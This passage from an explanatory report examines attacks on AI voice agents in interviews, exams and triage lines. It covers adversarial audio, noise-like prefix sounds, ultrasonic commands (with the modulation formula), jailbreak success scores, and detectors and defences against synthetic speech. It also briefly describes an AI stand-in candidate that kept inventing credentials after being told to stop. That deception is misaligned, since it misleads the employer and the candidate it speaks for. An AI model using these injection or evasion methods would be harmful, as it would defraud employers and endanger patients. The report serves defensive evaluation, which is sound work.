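The attackers had several advantages that a candidate would probably lack. They had white-box access to each model, and a change computed for one model did not work on the other two. They report tests only against their own hiring instructions. Each recording took about eight minutes to prepare on a data-centre graphics card, so the method suits set questions better than a live conversation. The audio also reached the models digitally, without passing through a loudspeaker, room or microphone.

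A traditional phone line would also hinder the attack, because it carries little sound below 300 hertz and much of the energy in the change to the audio is below 400 hertz. Roh and colleagues mention the standard phone codec as a possible channel but give no results for it.

### Would a recruiter notice?

Someone who played the recording would probably hear the change. At the setting used in the table, the English interviews had an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 7.3 decibels, so the speech had only about five times the energy of the change. In the banking comparison, the ratio was 5.8 decibels, or less than four times. AudioHijack's speech recordings measured about 29 decibels, or nearly 800 times, although that figure leaves out the added echo.

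The interviews scored 0.90 out of 1 on a software prediction of how easily people can understand speech, so the words should remain clear. But they scored only 1.7 on PESQ, a measure of sound quality whose scale ends at about 4.5. A recruiter would probably understand the answers but think the connection was bad. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that the added energy is audible but did not test whether listeners would find it suspicious.

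A quieter version raised the quality score to about 2.7 but lowered the success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni from 84% to 44%. Some trade-off between sound quality and success is hard to avoid. Codecs are designed to keep what people can hear and discard the rest, so a change that survives heavy compression tends to be audible.

### The loudspeaker, the room and noise suppression

A sound that travels through the air picks up echoes, loses some frequencies and mixes with background noise. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, measured the effect in a simulated room. Their universal perturbation made a recogniser identify almost any speaker as a person of the attacker's choice. It succeeded only 1.33% of the time without preparation for the room, but 90.19% of the time when they computed it over echoes from 100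 positions and tested it at 20 others.

They assumed that the attacker knows the layout of the room. A stranger often would not, but a candidate interviewed at home would.

Sadasivan and colleagues played a four-second sound through a laptop's speaker, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, aiming to make the model output "Hey Qwen". A version of the sound computed over copies with random time shifts, added noise and missing frequency bands worked in all ten runs. It still worked when the model was instructed to ignore background noise. A version computed without these alterations never worked.

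These ten runs tested one short phrase, with nobody speaking over the attack. The researchers gave the model the recording as a file, so the sound never passed through the software used in a real call.

That software might well have stopped it. A simple noise-reduction program cut the recorded sound's success rate from 100% to zero at full strength, but had no effect at three-quarters strength. Raising or lowering the recording's sample rate by a fifth also stopped the attack. But the attackers had not prepared for either treatment, and their other preparations worked, which suggests that they could have.

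Current calling software often suppresses noise with a neural network trained to keep speech and remove everything else. The network might remove a hiss or a strange tone, but it is less likely to remove a distortion that varies with the speech, and it should keep a spoken command. How well the published attacks survive noise suppression is still unclear.

### Live turns and unknown questions

A candidate can easily prepare an attack in advance for a set question. In a live interview, however, the agent may react to a detail in her last answer, and she has only a second or two to reply before the silence becomes awkward. Chen and colleagues needed 32 minutes to compute an AudioHijack attack for a one-minute clip and 107 minutes for a ten-minute one, even on the smallest model they tested.

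A short universal sound avoids this problem, because the candidate can play it before any answer. The strongest evidence comes from *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, October 2026), which attacked 13 openly available speech recognisers with sounds about one second long, shaped to resemble everyday noises such as phone notifications, car horns or ventilation.

One kind of sound adds the attacker's words to the start of the recogniser's transcript, before what the person really says. A second kind replaces the whole transcript with the attacker's text, and a third ruins the transcript. When played through a loudspeaker, the first kind succeeded 91.5% of the time and the second 89.5%, slightly less often than when the researchers fed the sounds in digitally. The sounds also worked with live human speech.

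A sound that people hear as noise but speech recognition transcribes as words is a serious threat to a cascaded system. A candidate's phone might seem to ping before she answers, and the transcript sent to the grader might then open with a false claim about the scoring rules, followed by a normal-looking answer. A recruiter who played the recording would hear only a ping before the answer. Somebody would have to compare the recording with the transcript to discover the attack.

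The attacker still has to know which recogniser the agent uses, because they compute the sound from that recogniser's internal workings. The sound must also be the first thing the recogniser receives in that turn, but many voice agents start processing a turn only when they detect speech, and might cut off a ping that comes before it. Noise suppression is designed to remove the sort of sound that *GhostPrefix* imitates. The success rates above are for digital files and loudspeaker playback, not phone calls.

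Attacks on audio language models had mostly targeted systems that take turns, according to *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (2026). Attacks that succeed on those systems may not succeed on agents that listen while they talk, because these agents have no clear start of a turn.

### When the weights are secret

An attacker without access to the target model's weights can compute a perturbation on a similar model and hope it transfers. AudioHijack's results on commercial agents suggest that success depends heavily on how similar the two models are, and Chen and colleagues describe transfer between model families as insufficient.

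An attacker may need only a public audio encoder, as in the attack by Ziv and colleagues, so an employer should ask the vendor whether any of the agent's sound-processing components are public.

Spoken words transfer much more easily, because any competent recogniser or audio language model will pick up a clear command. This is why the second-voice attacks in *Piggybacking on Perception* were black-box, meaning that Liu and colleagues had no access to the agents' weights or instructions. They made the extra voice louder and faster so that it would register during the user's speech. They also report success in some physical tests at different distances and angles, but warn against generalising beyond the devices and settings they tried.

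### Commands too high to hear

Ultrasonic attacks also deliver words, so they don't require the model's weights either. Adults rarely hear sounds above about 17,000 hertz, and nobody hears sounds far above 20,000. A microphone can still turn such a sound into ordinary speech because its output isn't perfectly proportional to air pressure.

Suppose x(t) is a recorded command. The attacker uses it to vary the strength of a very high tone with frequency f:

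s(t) = [1 + m·x(t)] · cos(2πft),

where m sets how strongly the command varies the tone. A perfect microphone would reproduce s(t), and a filter would then remove it as too high. A real microphone adds a small amount of the square of its input. Squaring s(t) gives

½ + m·x(t) + ½m²·x(t)², plus a part at twice the tone's frequency.

The filter removes the very high frequencies. The term m·x(t) is the original command, now at audible frequencies, and the term after it is distortion, which is small when m is small. This happens before the device digitises the sound, so codecs and recognisers receive the command as ordinary speech, and a phone line that carries nothing above 3,400 hertz does not block it.

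Early attacks of this kind needed special ultrasonic equipment. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, used an ordinary loudspeaker and frequencies between 17,000 and 22,000 hertz. They first played test tones to measure how speakers, rooms and microphones distorted the sound, then corrected the command for the average distortion. This let them deliver whole paragraphs instead of short commands.

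Ling and colleagues played jailbreak commands through a loudspeaker and scored how readily each model complied, from 0 to 1. Grok-4, which received a speech-recognition transcript of the recording, scored 0.78 with the loudspeaker one metre from the recording phone and 0.76 at four metres. Turning the loudspeaker 90 degrees to the side lowered the score to 0.70. Across three recording devices, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.78. Two audio language models that received the audio directly, GLM-4-Voice and Qwen-Omni-Turbo, scored 0.98 and 0.58.

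Thirty-two people aged 21 to 63 listened from about a metre away to the same background sounds with and without a hidden command, and tried to tell which was which. They were right 47.5% to 52.5% of the time, depending on the background, which is consistent with guessing. Teenagers often hear higher frequencies than adults, so the result may not hold in a school.

For a candidate alone at home, this method has little advantage over speaking, because the agent receives the same words either way and nobody else is in the room to overhear them. It also does not hide the command from a recruiter who listens to the recording, because the microphone turns the command into audible speech before the system records it. In the tests with background noise, the transcripts had word error rates of only 2% to 4%, so the recorded words must have been fairly clear.

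An inaudible command is more useful when someone in the room must not notice it. At a supervised test centre, a hidden loudspeaker could play a command that the invigilator cannot hear. A housemate could do the same to a candidate, or a relative to a patient on a triage call. The original high tone may leave no evidence, since two of the three recording devices filtered it out.

### Which attacks are practical

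The ranks below run from 1 (most practical) to 5 (least practical). They are judgements based on the equipment, knowledge and timing each attack needs, and none of the experiments compared all five attacks. The phone interview and the triage line are live and cascaded. The exam runs in a browser and uses an audio language model, and some of its questions are known in advance.

| Attack | Phone interview | Browser exam | Triage line |
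|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spoken instructions or false claims | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A short prepared sound before an answer | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A sound that garbles someone's speech | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| An ultrasonic command from a nearby loudspeaker | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| A prepared recording that survives compression | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Plain speech ranks first in every setting because it requires no equipment, preparation or access to model weights, and every part of the call is designed to preserve it.

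In a phone interview, a short prepared sound is the next most practical attack because it works with any question, provided the vendor uses a public recogniser and the sound still works after passing through the phone line. A fully prepared recording is the least practical, because the candidate would have to guess the question and the line would remove many of the frequencies the attack depends on.

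A browser exam suits prepared recordings much better. The student can feed a file straight into the call, the Opus codec keeps a wide range of frequencies, and if she knows the question in advance, she has plenty of time to compute the altered audio. She still needs the model's weights, so this rank applies only if the examiner uses a downloadable model or a close relative of one. If the model were secret and the questions unpredictable, the prepared recording would rank last here too.

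On a triage line, garbling ranks second because the attacker doesn't need to control the wording of the transcript. Leaving one symptom out of it may be enough to send an urgent caller to the routine queue. Few people would have a reason to attempt this, and ordinary line noise is much more likely to cause the same error.

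## Synthetic voices and AI stand-ins

Besides using spoken injections or altered audio to change how a model handles an answer, a candidate can change who or what gives the answer. A synthetic voice is speech that a machine generates or converts, whether or not it imitates a real person. A candidate can use one without knowing anything about the agent's model. The agent receives it as ordinary speech, and the answers need not contain an injected instruction or a perturbation.

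### Four cases that leave different evidence

Voice-cloning software takes a short sample of a person's speech and can then read any text aloud in a similar voice. In *HoliAntiSpoof*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) cloned speakers' voices to create fake lines for a set of test conversations. If the original line lasted more than two seconds, they used it as the only sample.

Cloning a voice helps an impostor only when someone or something can check it against the real one. A teacher may recognise a student's voice, or software may compare a caller with an earlier recording. An employer interviewing a stranger has no known voice to compare, so an impostor with a stolen name can use any voice. Comparing a clone with an earlier recording is a weak test, because cloning software is designed to match the real voice. The audio may still contain faint traces of the software that generated it.

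In voice conversion, a real person speaks live while software changes how they sound. One expert could take interviews for ten clients in ten different voices. The words, hesitations and mistakes are human, so the transcript contains no sign of the conversion. The audio may contain traces of it, and on a video call the lips may lag behind the sound. If the client gets the job, colleagues will hear a different voice unless the client keeps using the software.

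An AI stand-in is a second voice agent that answers in the candidate's place. A language model composes each answer and a speech generator reads it aloud, perhaps in a clone of the candidate's voice. The generator may leave traces in the audio. Very even timing or polished sentences might also raise suspicion, but some people speak that way.

In live coaching, a real candidate reads answers that an AI supplies during the interview. The voice is genuine, so there is no synthetic speech to detect. United Nations University describes software that shows suggestions in a see-through window hidden from ordinary screen sharing, and smart glasses that could also show them. A voice agent without a camera could not see either.

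The remaining evidence is the candidate's behaviour. In Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026), the Manchester recruiter Chris Morrow lists three warning signs: a delay before each answer, filler such as "That's a good question", and unnaturally formal language. The article adds that none of these is proof. A voice agent can time pauses much more precisely than a recruiter, but long pauses are also normal for someone who is nervous, stammers or is working in a second language.

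A human stand-in who uses their own voice leaves no synthetic traces either. If the employer has never heard the real applicant, the recording will sound like an honest interview.

### Documented cases and official warnings

In June 2022, the FBI's *Deepfakes and Stolen PII Utilized to Apply for Remote Work Positions* warned of a rise in complaints about fake applicants using stolen PII (personally identifiable information, such as names and identity numbers). Some complaints described faked voices in online interviews, where the applicant's lips did not match the speech, or a cough or sneeze did not match the picture. The FBI called these "potentially" voice deepfakes, and a poor connection can also put sound and picture out of step. In some cases, background checks showed that the applicant's details belonged to somebody else.

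The best-known offenders are North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities. On July 31, 2026, agencies from 11 countries published a joint warning, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). It describes how these workers fund North Korea's weapons programmes and pose an insider threat to the companies that hire them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary of the alert, the workers increasingly use AI to hide who they are.

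Their accomplices may also attend online interviews in a worker's place or coach the worker through one, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Neither method requires a synthetic voice, so an employer that relies on a synthetic-speech detector would miss both.

The evidence for live deepfakes is partly inference. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the security firm CrowdStrike thought one North Korean group was "very likely" using them in video interviews. CrowdStrike had seen North Korean workers search for face-swapping apps and pay for deepfake subscriptions. It also said the technology could plausibly let one person interview for the same job several times under different identities.

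In an April article, Fortune (2025) described an interviewer, Moczadło, who suspected that a candidate's face was fake. Moczadło asked the candidate to put a hand in front of his face, because an obstruction can break the illusion. The candidate ignored the request twice, and Moczadło ended the interview. The refusal is strong grounds for suspicion, but it does not show what software the candidate was using or whether his voice was synthetic.

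These reports all concern interviews in general, and the detailed ones involve video. A phone interview with a voice agent provides no face to compare with the voice, so the lack of well-documented cases involving voice agents is only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

A video from October 2026, with nearly four million views, appears to show a more extreme case, in which an AI candidate called Victor meets an AI recruiter called Pat. Bored Panda reports that an influencer named Graham staged it, using his own scenario. Victor described the fictional Graham, a marketing coordinator, as a senior manager with four direct reports. Graham told Victor to stop inventing things, but Victor soon exaggerated again. The video isn't evidence that a stand-in has got anyone a job, but it demonstrates a risk to the candidate, because a stand-in can tell lies that the candidate doesn't know about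 and will later have to explain.

### What the surveys counted

In October 2026, the Institute of Student Employers, whose members recruit graduates and apprentices in the UK, reported that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by candidates, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024 (ISE, 2026). The most common forms were unauthorised AI use in interviews and in online assessments. According to Tech Times UK, citing the Guardian's report on the survey, 66% of employers reported at least one graduate misusing AI in an interview.

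These are shares of employers, and the share of candidates who cheat could be far smaller. If only 1% of candidates cheated, an employer that interviewed 200 people would still have an 87% chance of meeting at least one cheat (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). The 92% figure also combines suspected and proven cheating, and it covers much more than synthetic voices.

A second widely repeated figure, given in TechRadar's headline on *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026), is that 90% of recruiters admit rejecting real candidates they thought were AI. The figure appears to come from Greenhouse, a hiring-software company that promotes voice AI interviews. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates because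 their applications seemed fake or AI-generated. Greenhouse surveyed 500 people in those two countries and, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026), 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers across five countries in total.

So the figure covers written applications and measures what employers believe. They seldom find out whether an application they rejected was genuine. Greenhouse also has a commercial interest in the result, since its chief executive proposes to solve the problem by offering every applicant an AI voice interview. The survey is still a reason to take wrongful rejection seriously, because most employers seem to think they have already rejected genuine applications.

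Only a few surveys cover fake voices. NextShark's *Job recruiters face growing flood of AI-generated resumes and deepfakes* describes a 2025 Software Finder survey of 874 human-resources professionals, 17% of whom said they had detected voice cloning or voice filters in interviews. HR Dive reports that in Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 32% of US hiring managers had caught or suspected fake voices or backgrounds, which were counted together. The careers company Resume Genius found that 17% of hiring managers had encountered deepfakes in video interviews.

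None of these surveys included a check of the recordings. Recruiters may have mistaken bad connections for fakes, which would raise the count, and they could not report the fakes that fooled them, which would lower it. The surveys therefore give no usable estimate of how many interviews involve a synthetic voice.

### How synthetic speech detectors work

A detector gives each recording a score for how likely the speech is to be synthetic, and flags recordings that score above a threshold the operator sets. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real people.

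Early detectors relied on hand-designed acoustic measurements. Later ones learn patterns directly from the waveform, or start with a general speech model such as WavLM and add a classifier that separates real speech from fake. Developers train both of these later types on large sets of labelled examples.

Xu, Ren and colleagues explain that different kinds of fake leave different traces. Text-to-speech software introduces small distortions into the waveform. Voice conversion can change the apparent speaker and emotion, sometimes unnaturally. Editing distorts only part of an otherwise real recording. A detector may overfit, learning the quirks of the generators in its training data and missing fakes from others.

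An interviewer built on an audio language model may not be able to detect fake speech, because its audio encoder has learned mainly to recognise words and sounds, and this training may suppress the faint distortions that reveal a fake. Xu, Ren and colleagues therefore retrained the encoder of Qwen2.5-Omni and trained a small set of adjustments to its language model. Their detector, HoliAntiSpoof, labels speech as real or fake, identifies which of six methods was used to fake it, marks which seconds are fake and describes how an edit may have changed the meaning.

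Marking which seconds are synthetic would help with recorded interviews, where a candidate might replace only one weak answer. One of the new data sets resembles this situation, with 2,475 conversations in which a cloned voice replaces one line with a different one. A second language model checked that the new line fitted the conversation.

Two of HoliAntiSpoof's six categories could lead a detector to flag honest candidates. They cover speech that software has compressed into a simplified description and then rebuilt, which need not change the words or the speaker. Some noise-suppression tools and neural codecs also rebuild speech, so a detector might flag a candidate because of her headset's software. An operator should test for this with the calling software its candidates use.

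### What happens with new generators and phone codecs

Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. A perfect detector has a rate of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

The ASVspoof 2021 challenge tested detectors from many research teams. The best entry had an equal error rate of 1.32% on speech that had passed through phone and internet-call codecs. On a separate task with compressed speech and unfamiliar sources, the best rate was 15.64%. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that detectors were fairly robust to transmission but generalised poorly to different sources.

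Codecs are still a problem for detectors not trained to handle them. A traditional phone line removes the higher frequencies, along with any traces of synthesis there, and compression adds its own distortions. Developers can prepare a detector for this by passing its training data through common codecs, but they have no way to train it on generators that don't exist yet.

Those results predate today's voice generators. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025), tested detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024. Its measure was the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real recording, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Openly available audio detectors scored 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks, a drop that would take a detector from near 1 to close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better than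 the openly available ones.

Xu, Ren and colleagues report that HoliAntiSpoof beat conventional detectors, both on data similar to its training data and on languages and generators it had not been trained on. In preliminary tests, it improved further when they included a few labelled examples in its input, without retraining it. An operator could use this method to respond quickly to a new generator, provided samples of its output are available.

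An adaptive attacker can also target the detector, as in the phone-line study *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*. A less skilled candidate could try several voice generators against a public detector and use the one that best evades it. A vendor's accuracy figure means little unless the vendor states which generators, codecs and attackers the test included and whether it followed a published standard.

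### Most flags can be wrong

Suppose an employer runs 10,000 interviews, and the candidate uses a synthetic voice in 1% of them. The employer's detector catches 95% of synthetic voices and wrongly flags 2% of real ones.

The detector flags 95 of the 100 synthetic interviews and 198 of the 9,900 real ones, so only 95 of its 293 flags, about 32%, are correct. If the employer rejects everyone flagged, it turns away about two real people for every synthetic interview it stops.

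In general, if r is the share of interviews that are synthetic, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = r·d ÷ [ r·d + (1 − r)·f ].

The table shows the formula's results for the same 10,000 interviews. The second and third rows use the best equal error rates from ASVspoof 2021 to show what such rates would mean in practice.

| Detector | Fakes flagged, out of 100 | Real people flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of flags that are correct |
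|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1.32% equal error rate | 99 | 131 | 43% |
| 15.64% equal error rate | 84 | 1,548 | 5% |

The share of interviews that are synthetic matters as much as the quality of the detector. If a detector caught 95% of synthetic interviews and wrongly flagged 2% of real ones, 84% of its flags would be correct if one in ten interviews were synthetic, but fewer than 5% would be if one in a thousand were. An employer rarely knows what share of its own interviews are synthetic, and can't learn this from the surveys.

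Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but in practice the employer would also miss more fakes. If 1% of interviews are synthetic, making half the flags correct would require a false alarm rate of about 0.96% with no loss of detection.

This calculation doesn't account for live coaching. If 500 of the real speakers were reading answers from an AI, the detector would flag about ten of them, and only by chance.

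Employers already act on suspicions like these. In the Software Finder survey, 40% of respondents had declined candidates flagged for identity manipulation. Some of those flags may have been based on good evidence, such as a stolen identity document. A flag from a speech detector is much weaker evidence, so a person should check further.

### Alternatives to detection

An employer can check who is speaking, or whether they can do the work, without determining whether the voice is synthetic. The table compares five measures, all applied to a remote voice interview except the supervised room. The entries are judgements, and no experiment has compared all five measures.

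| Measure | Cloned voice | Converted voice | AI stand-in | Live coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech detector | Sometimes helps | Sometimes helps | Sometimes helps | No help |
| Identity check tied to the session | Helps if the same person then speaks | Helps if the same person then speaks | Helps if the same person then speaks | No help |
| Live challenge | Sometimes helps | Sometimes helps | Sometimes helps | No help |
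| Supervised room | Strong, with an identity check | Strong, with an identity check | Strong | Strong, if staff control devices |
| Follow-up questions | Little help against an expert | Little help against an expert | Little help against a good model | Sometimes helps |

**Identity checks.** A typical check compares a live picture of the candidate with an identity document. If the candidate completes it on Monday and receives an interview link for Thursday, anyone who has the link can take the interview. Tying the check to the session means doing it immediately before the interview, on the same device, and repeating it unannounced. Even then, a candidate can pass the check and let an AI speak. Keeping the camera on would make this harder but would remove some of the privacy and convenience of a voice interview.

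Ordinary records also help. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) lists mismatches between a person's claimed home, identity documents and the address for a work laptop, and notes that some North Korean workers have reused phone numbers and email addresses in several applications. An employer can check these details without analysing anybody's voice, and a mismatch is easier to explain to the candidate than a detector's score.

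**Live challenges.** A challenge is a request to do something that a fake may handle badly, such as moving a hand across the face on video. In a voice interview, the request might be to whisper, hum a tune or repeat an odd phrase, since a voice converter may have been trained on little besides normal speech. A good speech generator can read out the odd phrase, so that test is weak on its own. Challenges also become less effective quickly, because developers can train the next version on them.

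Skadden says that these workers are often reluctant to join live video or spontaneous verification calls. An unannounced call is therefore an easy way to test a candidate. But a refusal needs careful interpretation, since the candidate may be at work, looking after a child or unable to use the phone.

**Supervised rooms** are the only measure in the table that deals well with all four cases. A test centre can check identity at the door, provide the microphone and take away phones and glasses. This is expensive for first-round interviews and useless for a patient who needs advice now, but an exam board or an employer with a short list can often justify the expense. Meeting someone in person is not enough without the identity check. According to Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting voice fraud, the July 2026 alert lists in-person interviews as one form of stronger verification but warns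 that stand-ins may appear in person too.

**Follow-up questions.** United Nations University calls probing follow-ups "the single most effective human-led defense", arguing that people reading from a script falter when pressed. It gives no measurement, and some of its other claims rely on vendors. The reasoning is sound for prepared scripts but less convincing for live coaching, because the AI also receives the follow-up and can supply an answer within seconds.

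Asking "Who approved that design, and may we ask them?" is more useful than asking "Why did you choose it?" because it produces a claim that the employer can check, rather than inviting another fluent answer. In the staged video, Pat could have kept asking Victor about Graham's four direct reports and received excellent answers, but a call to his employer would have shown whether those answers were true.

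Greenhouse found that 90% of employers in the UK and Ireland had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, and nearly half had added another human interview. The extra interview helps most if candidates can't use AI tools during it. On a second video call from home, a coached candidate can use the same hidden window as on the first.

Employers can also tell candidates how they may use AI. ISE reports that 82% now do, up from 55% in 2025. This guidance should reduce the number of honest candidates who unknowingly break a rule, though it won't stop fraudsters. In the ISE survey for 2025, 30% of employers had no approach to detecting or dealing with misconduct.

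### People who speak through a machine

Some people cannot speak, or cannot speak clearly, and use a device that reads out what they type. A detector that flags their speech as synthetic is technically correct, but an employer would be wrong to conclude from this that the candidate is a fraud. Someone with a progressive illness may use a clone of their own earlier voice, which every test for cloning should flag.

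This problem is hard to see in average error rates. Suppose ten of the 9,900 real candidates use a speech synthesiser. If the detector flags all ten, the overall false alarm rate rises by about a tenth of a percentage point, while the rate for those ten people is 100%. An operator therefore has to test the detector separately on synthesiser users.

Detectors may also wrongly flag people with atypical speech. A person who stammers, speaks with an artificial larynx or has slurred speech after a stroke may sound unlike anyone in the detector's training data. How often detectors flag such people is unclear. Systems that look for live coaching may be worse, since they treat a long pause as a warning sign. United Nations University notes that automated monitoring can flag movements, gaze or communication linked to conditions such as autism, Tourette's and cerebral palsy. It also cites a 2022 study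 in which exam-monitoring software flagged students with darker skin more often. That software relied on video, so the result is not direct evidence about voice systems, but it shows that false alarms can affect some groups more than others.

Live challenges can exclude the same people. Someone who uses an artificial larynx may be unable to whisper or hum on request, and someone who types replies will always answer with a delay. The operator should offer a way to declare a device or speech condition before the session and another way to confirm identity, and should keep the declaration from the grader. A candidate who declares a device only after being flagged may still be telling the truth, because many people reasonably prefer not to reveal a disability to an employer.

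On a triage line, a synthetic voice should never be a reason to end a call or lower its priority. The caller may be a patient who cannot speak, or an AI assistant that a patient has asked to phone the clinic. An assistant might misreport a symptom, so a nurse may need to speak to the patient or somebody with them. If a caller using a cloned voice asks for another person's medical records, the clinic can withhold them until it has confirmed the caller's identity, and still deal with any symptoms the caller reports.

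### Whether the voice itself changes the score

Nobody appears to have measured whether assessment agents score the same answer differently when it is spoken in a synthetic voice. If they do, a candidate might cheat by converting her voice just to sound more confident, and people who can speak only through a synthetic voice could be scored unfairly.

Synthetic voices could plausibly receive different scores from human ones. In a cascaded system, a speech generator that pronounces every word clearly may cause fewer recognition errors than a tired candidate with a strong accent and a cheap microphone, and fewer errors could mean a higher score. A poor generator could have the opposite effect. An audio language model, or any grader that rates confidence, might also respond to pace, tone or an even delivery.

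To measure how synthetic speech affects an agent's scores, a tester would record real people answering the questions, then make a voice-converted version and a fully synthetic version of each answer with the same words. The agent would grade each version several times. The score shift is the average difference in score between a synthetic version and its original. The tester should report it separately for different accents and for people with atypical speech, and check how often it changes whether someone passes.

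A test of how a synthetic voice affects scores must keep the words the same. An AI stand-in changes both the voice and the answer, so a higher score may come entirely from the answer. If a cascaded system produces identical transcripts of the original and synthetic versions, any difference in score is random variation.

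## Checking the audio before it reaches the model

Besides testing whether a voice is synthetic, an operator can test whether someone has tampered with the audio of an answer. Some checks run before the model receives the audio, while others monitor or change how the model processes it. In laboratory tests the best checks catch nearly all altered recordings, though they usually do worse against an attacker who knows about them. Most of the evidence comes from older systems. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have evaluated most defences at this stage on speech recognition, speaker verification or speech privacy, and that it is less clear how well they work for audio language models.

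### Changing the audio and comparing the transcripts

An adversarial perturbation has to fit a recording precisely, so a small further change to the recording often breaks it. Ordinary speech usually survives the same change. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, turned this difference into a detector. A speech recogniser transcribes the original recording x and a changed copy g(x), and the detector flags the recording if

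CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t.

C(x) is the recogniser's transcript of x, and t is a threshold that the operator sets. CER is the character error rate, the number of single-character edits that turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

The researchers tried five ways of changing the audio. Three were simple: lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, rounding off each sample, and turning down very low and very high frequencies. The other two rebuilt the speech from a simplified description, either a mel spectrogram, which records the energy in 80 frequency bands spaced roughly as people hear pitch, or a mathematical model of the vocal tract.

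When the attacker didn't know about the detector, the mel version correctly classified every recording in tests of attacks by Carlini and Wagner and by Qin and colleagues. It was 92% accurate on a universal perturbation that only garbled the words, while the other four versions were 83% to 88% accurate. Garbled speech is harder to detect because its transcript still resembles the original. The lower accuracy on garbled speech is a significant weakness for a triage line.

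An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a perturbation d that produces the same false transcript y from both copies, by minimising

L(C(x + d), y) + L(C(g(x + d)), y).

This reduced the three simple versions to guessing, with perturbations that peaked at least 32 decibels below the speech. The two versions that rebuilt the speech were harder to defeat. The table shows their accuracy as Hussain and colleagues allowed louder perturbations. Guessing would give 50%.

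| Peak of the perturbation | Mel spectrogram | Vocal-tract model |
|---|---:|---:|
| 29 decibels below the speech | 95.5% | 86.0% |
| 23.5 decibels below | 84.0% | 72.5% |
| 15 to 17 decibels below | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The perturbation is 15 decibels below the speech, so it peaks at about 18% of the speech's amplitude and is easy to hear. Hussain and colleagues reasonably count this as a success for the defence. The defence protects an interview less well, because people can mistake an audible change for a bad connection.

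Rebuilding the speech from a mel spectrogram took 0.57 seconds per recording on an ordinary processor, and the simple changes took 0.15 seconds or less. The recogniser can transcribe both copies at once, which doubles the computation. An extra half-second would be noticeable in a live interview but makes no difference to a grader that works afterwards.

An earlier detector transcribed the first part of a recording separately and checked whether it matched the start of the full transcript. Its developers reported a score of 0.936, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, the same detector scored 0.527 against a different kind of attack. Hussain and colleagues cite a later attack that fooled it every time.

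Instead of comparing two versions, the operator can simply disrupt the perturbation and pass on the result. Compression does this, though attackers have already found ways around it. Another method is to add random noise. In *Adversarial Example Devastation and Detection on Speech Recognition System* (2021), attacks on a recogniser of spoken commands still succeeded 52.5% of the time with very faint noise. Noise ten times as strong lowered this to 10.6% with no loss of accuracy. The strongest noise lowered it to 1.8%, but accuracy fell from 93.8% with the faintest noise to 88.8%. (Randomised smoothing develops the same idea into a mathematical guarantee.)

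These methods are harder to apply to an audio language model, which produces no transcript to compare. When Chen and colleagues tested their AudioHijack attack, they adapted WaveGuard to compare the model's next-word probabilities. The adapted defence scored below 0.6 with all four audio changes they tried, perhaps because those changes fail to remove perturbations that imitate room echo. They did not try rebuilding the speech from a mel spectrogram, the strongest version in the original WaveGuard tests. An operator could run a separate recogniser beside the audio model, but a perturbation computed for the audio model might leave the recogniser's transcripts unchanged.

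### Comparing two speech recognisers

*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that sends each recording to several speech recognisers and compares their transcripts. The method applies a principle used in airliners, which run flight-control programs that separate teams wrote independently because those programs are unlikely to share the same fault. The detector converts the transcripts to a phonetic code before measuring their similarity, so that different spellings of the same sounds don't cause false alarms. A small classifier then decides whether the transcripts differ enough to suggest an attack.

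The detector was 99.88% accurate on the attacks that existed at the time, but those attacks were fragile. In one test, changing a single setting of the recogniser Kaldi made attacks built for it fail. Zeng and colleagues expected attackers to improve, so they also trained the detector on invented similarity scores representing attacks that would fool several recognisers but not all.

To beat this defence, an attacker needs one sound that makes every recogniser produce the same false words. That is still hard to do, provided the recognisers are truly different. Two products sold under different names may both use Whisper's public encoder, so an operator should ask what each one contains.

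A second recogniser seems especially useful against the short prepared sounds in *GhostPrefix*, which resemble phone notifications but put words into the transcript. The attacker computes each sound for one recogniser, so a different recogniser would probably not produce the same words. There appears to be no published test of this.

Comparing transcripts works best when the attacker replaces a whole sentence. If a patient says "I have no chest pain" and an attack removes the "no", the transcripts differ by three edits out of 20 characters, a character error rate of 0.15. Two recognisers could easily differ by more than that over an unfamiliar surname, so a threshold low enough to catch the missing "no" would also flag many honest answers. For critical facts, the agent can compare specific words instead of overall similarity, or ask the caller to confirm.

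### Separating the voices

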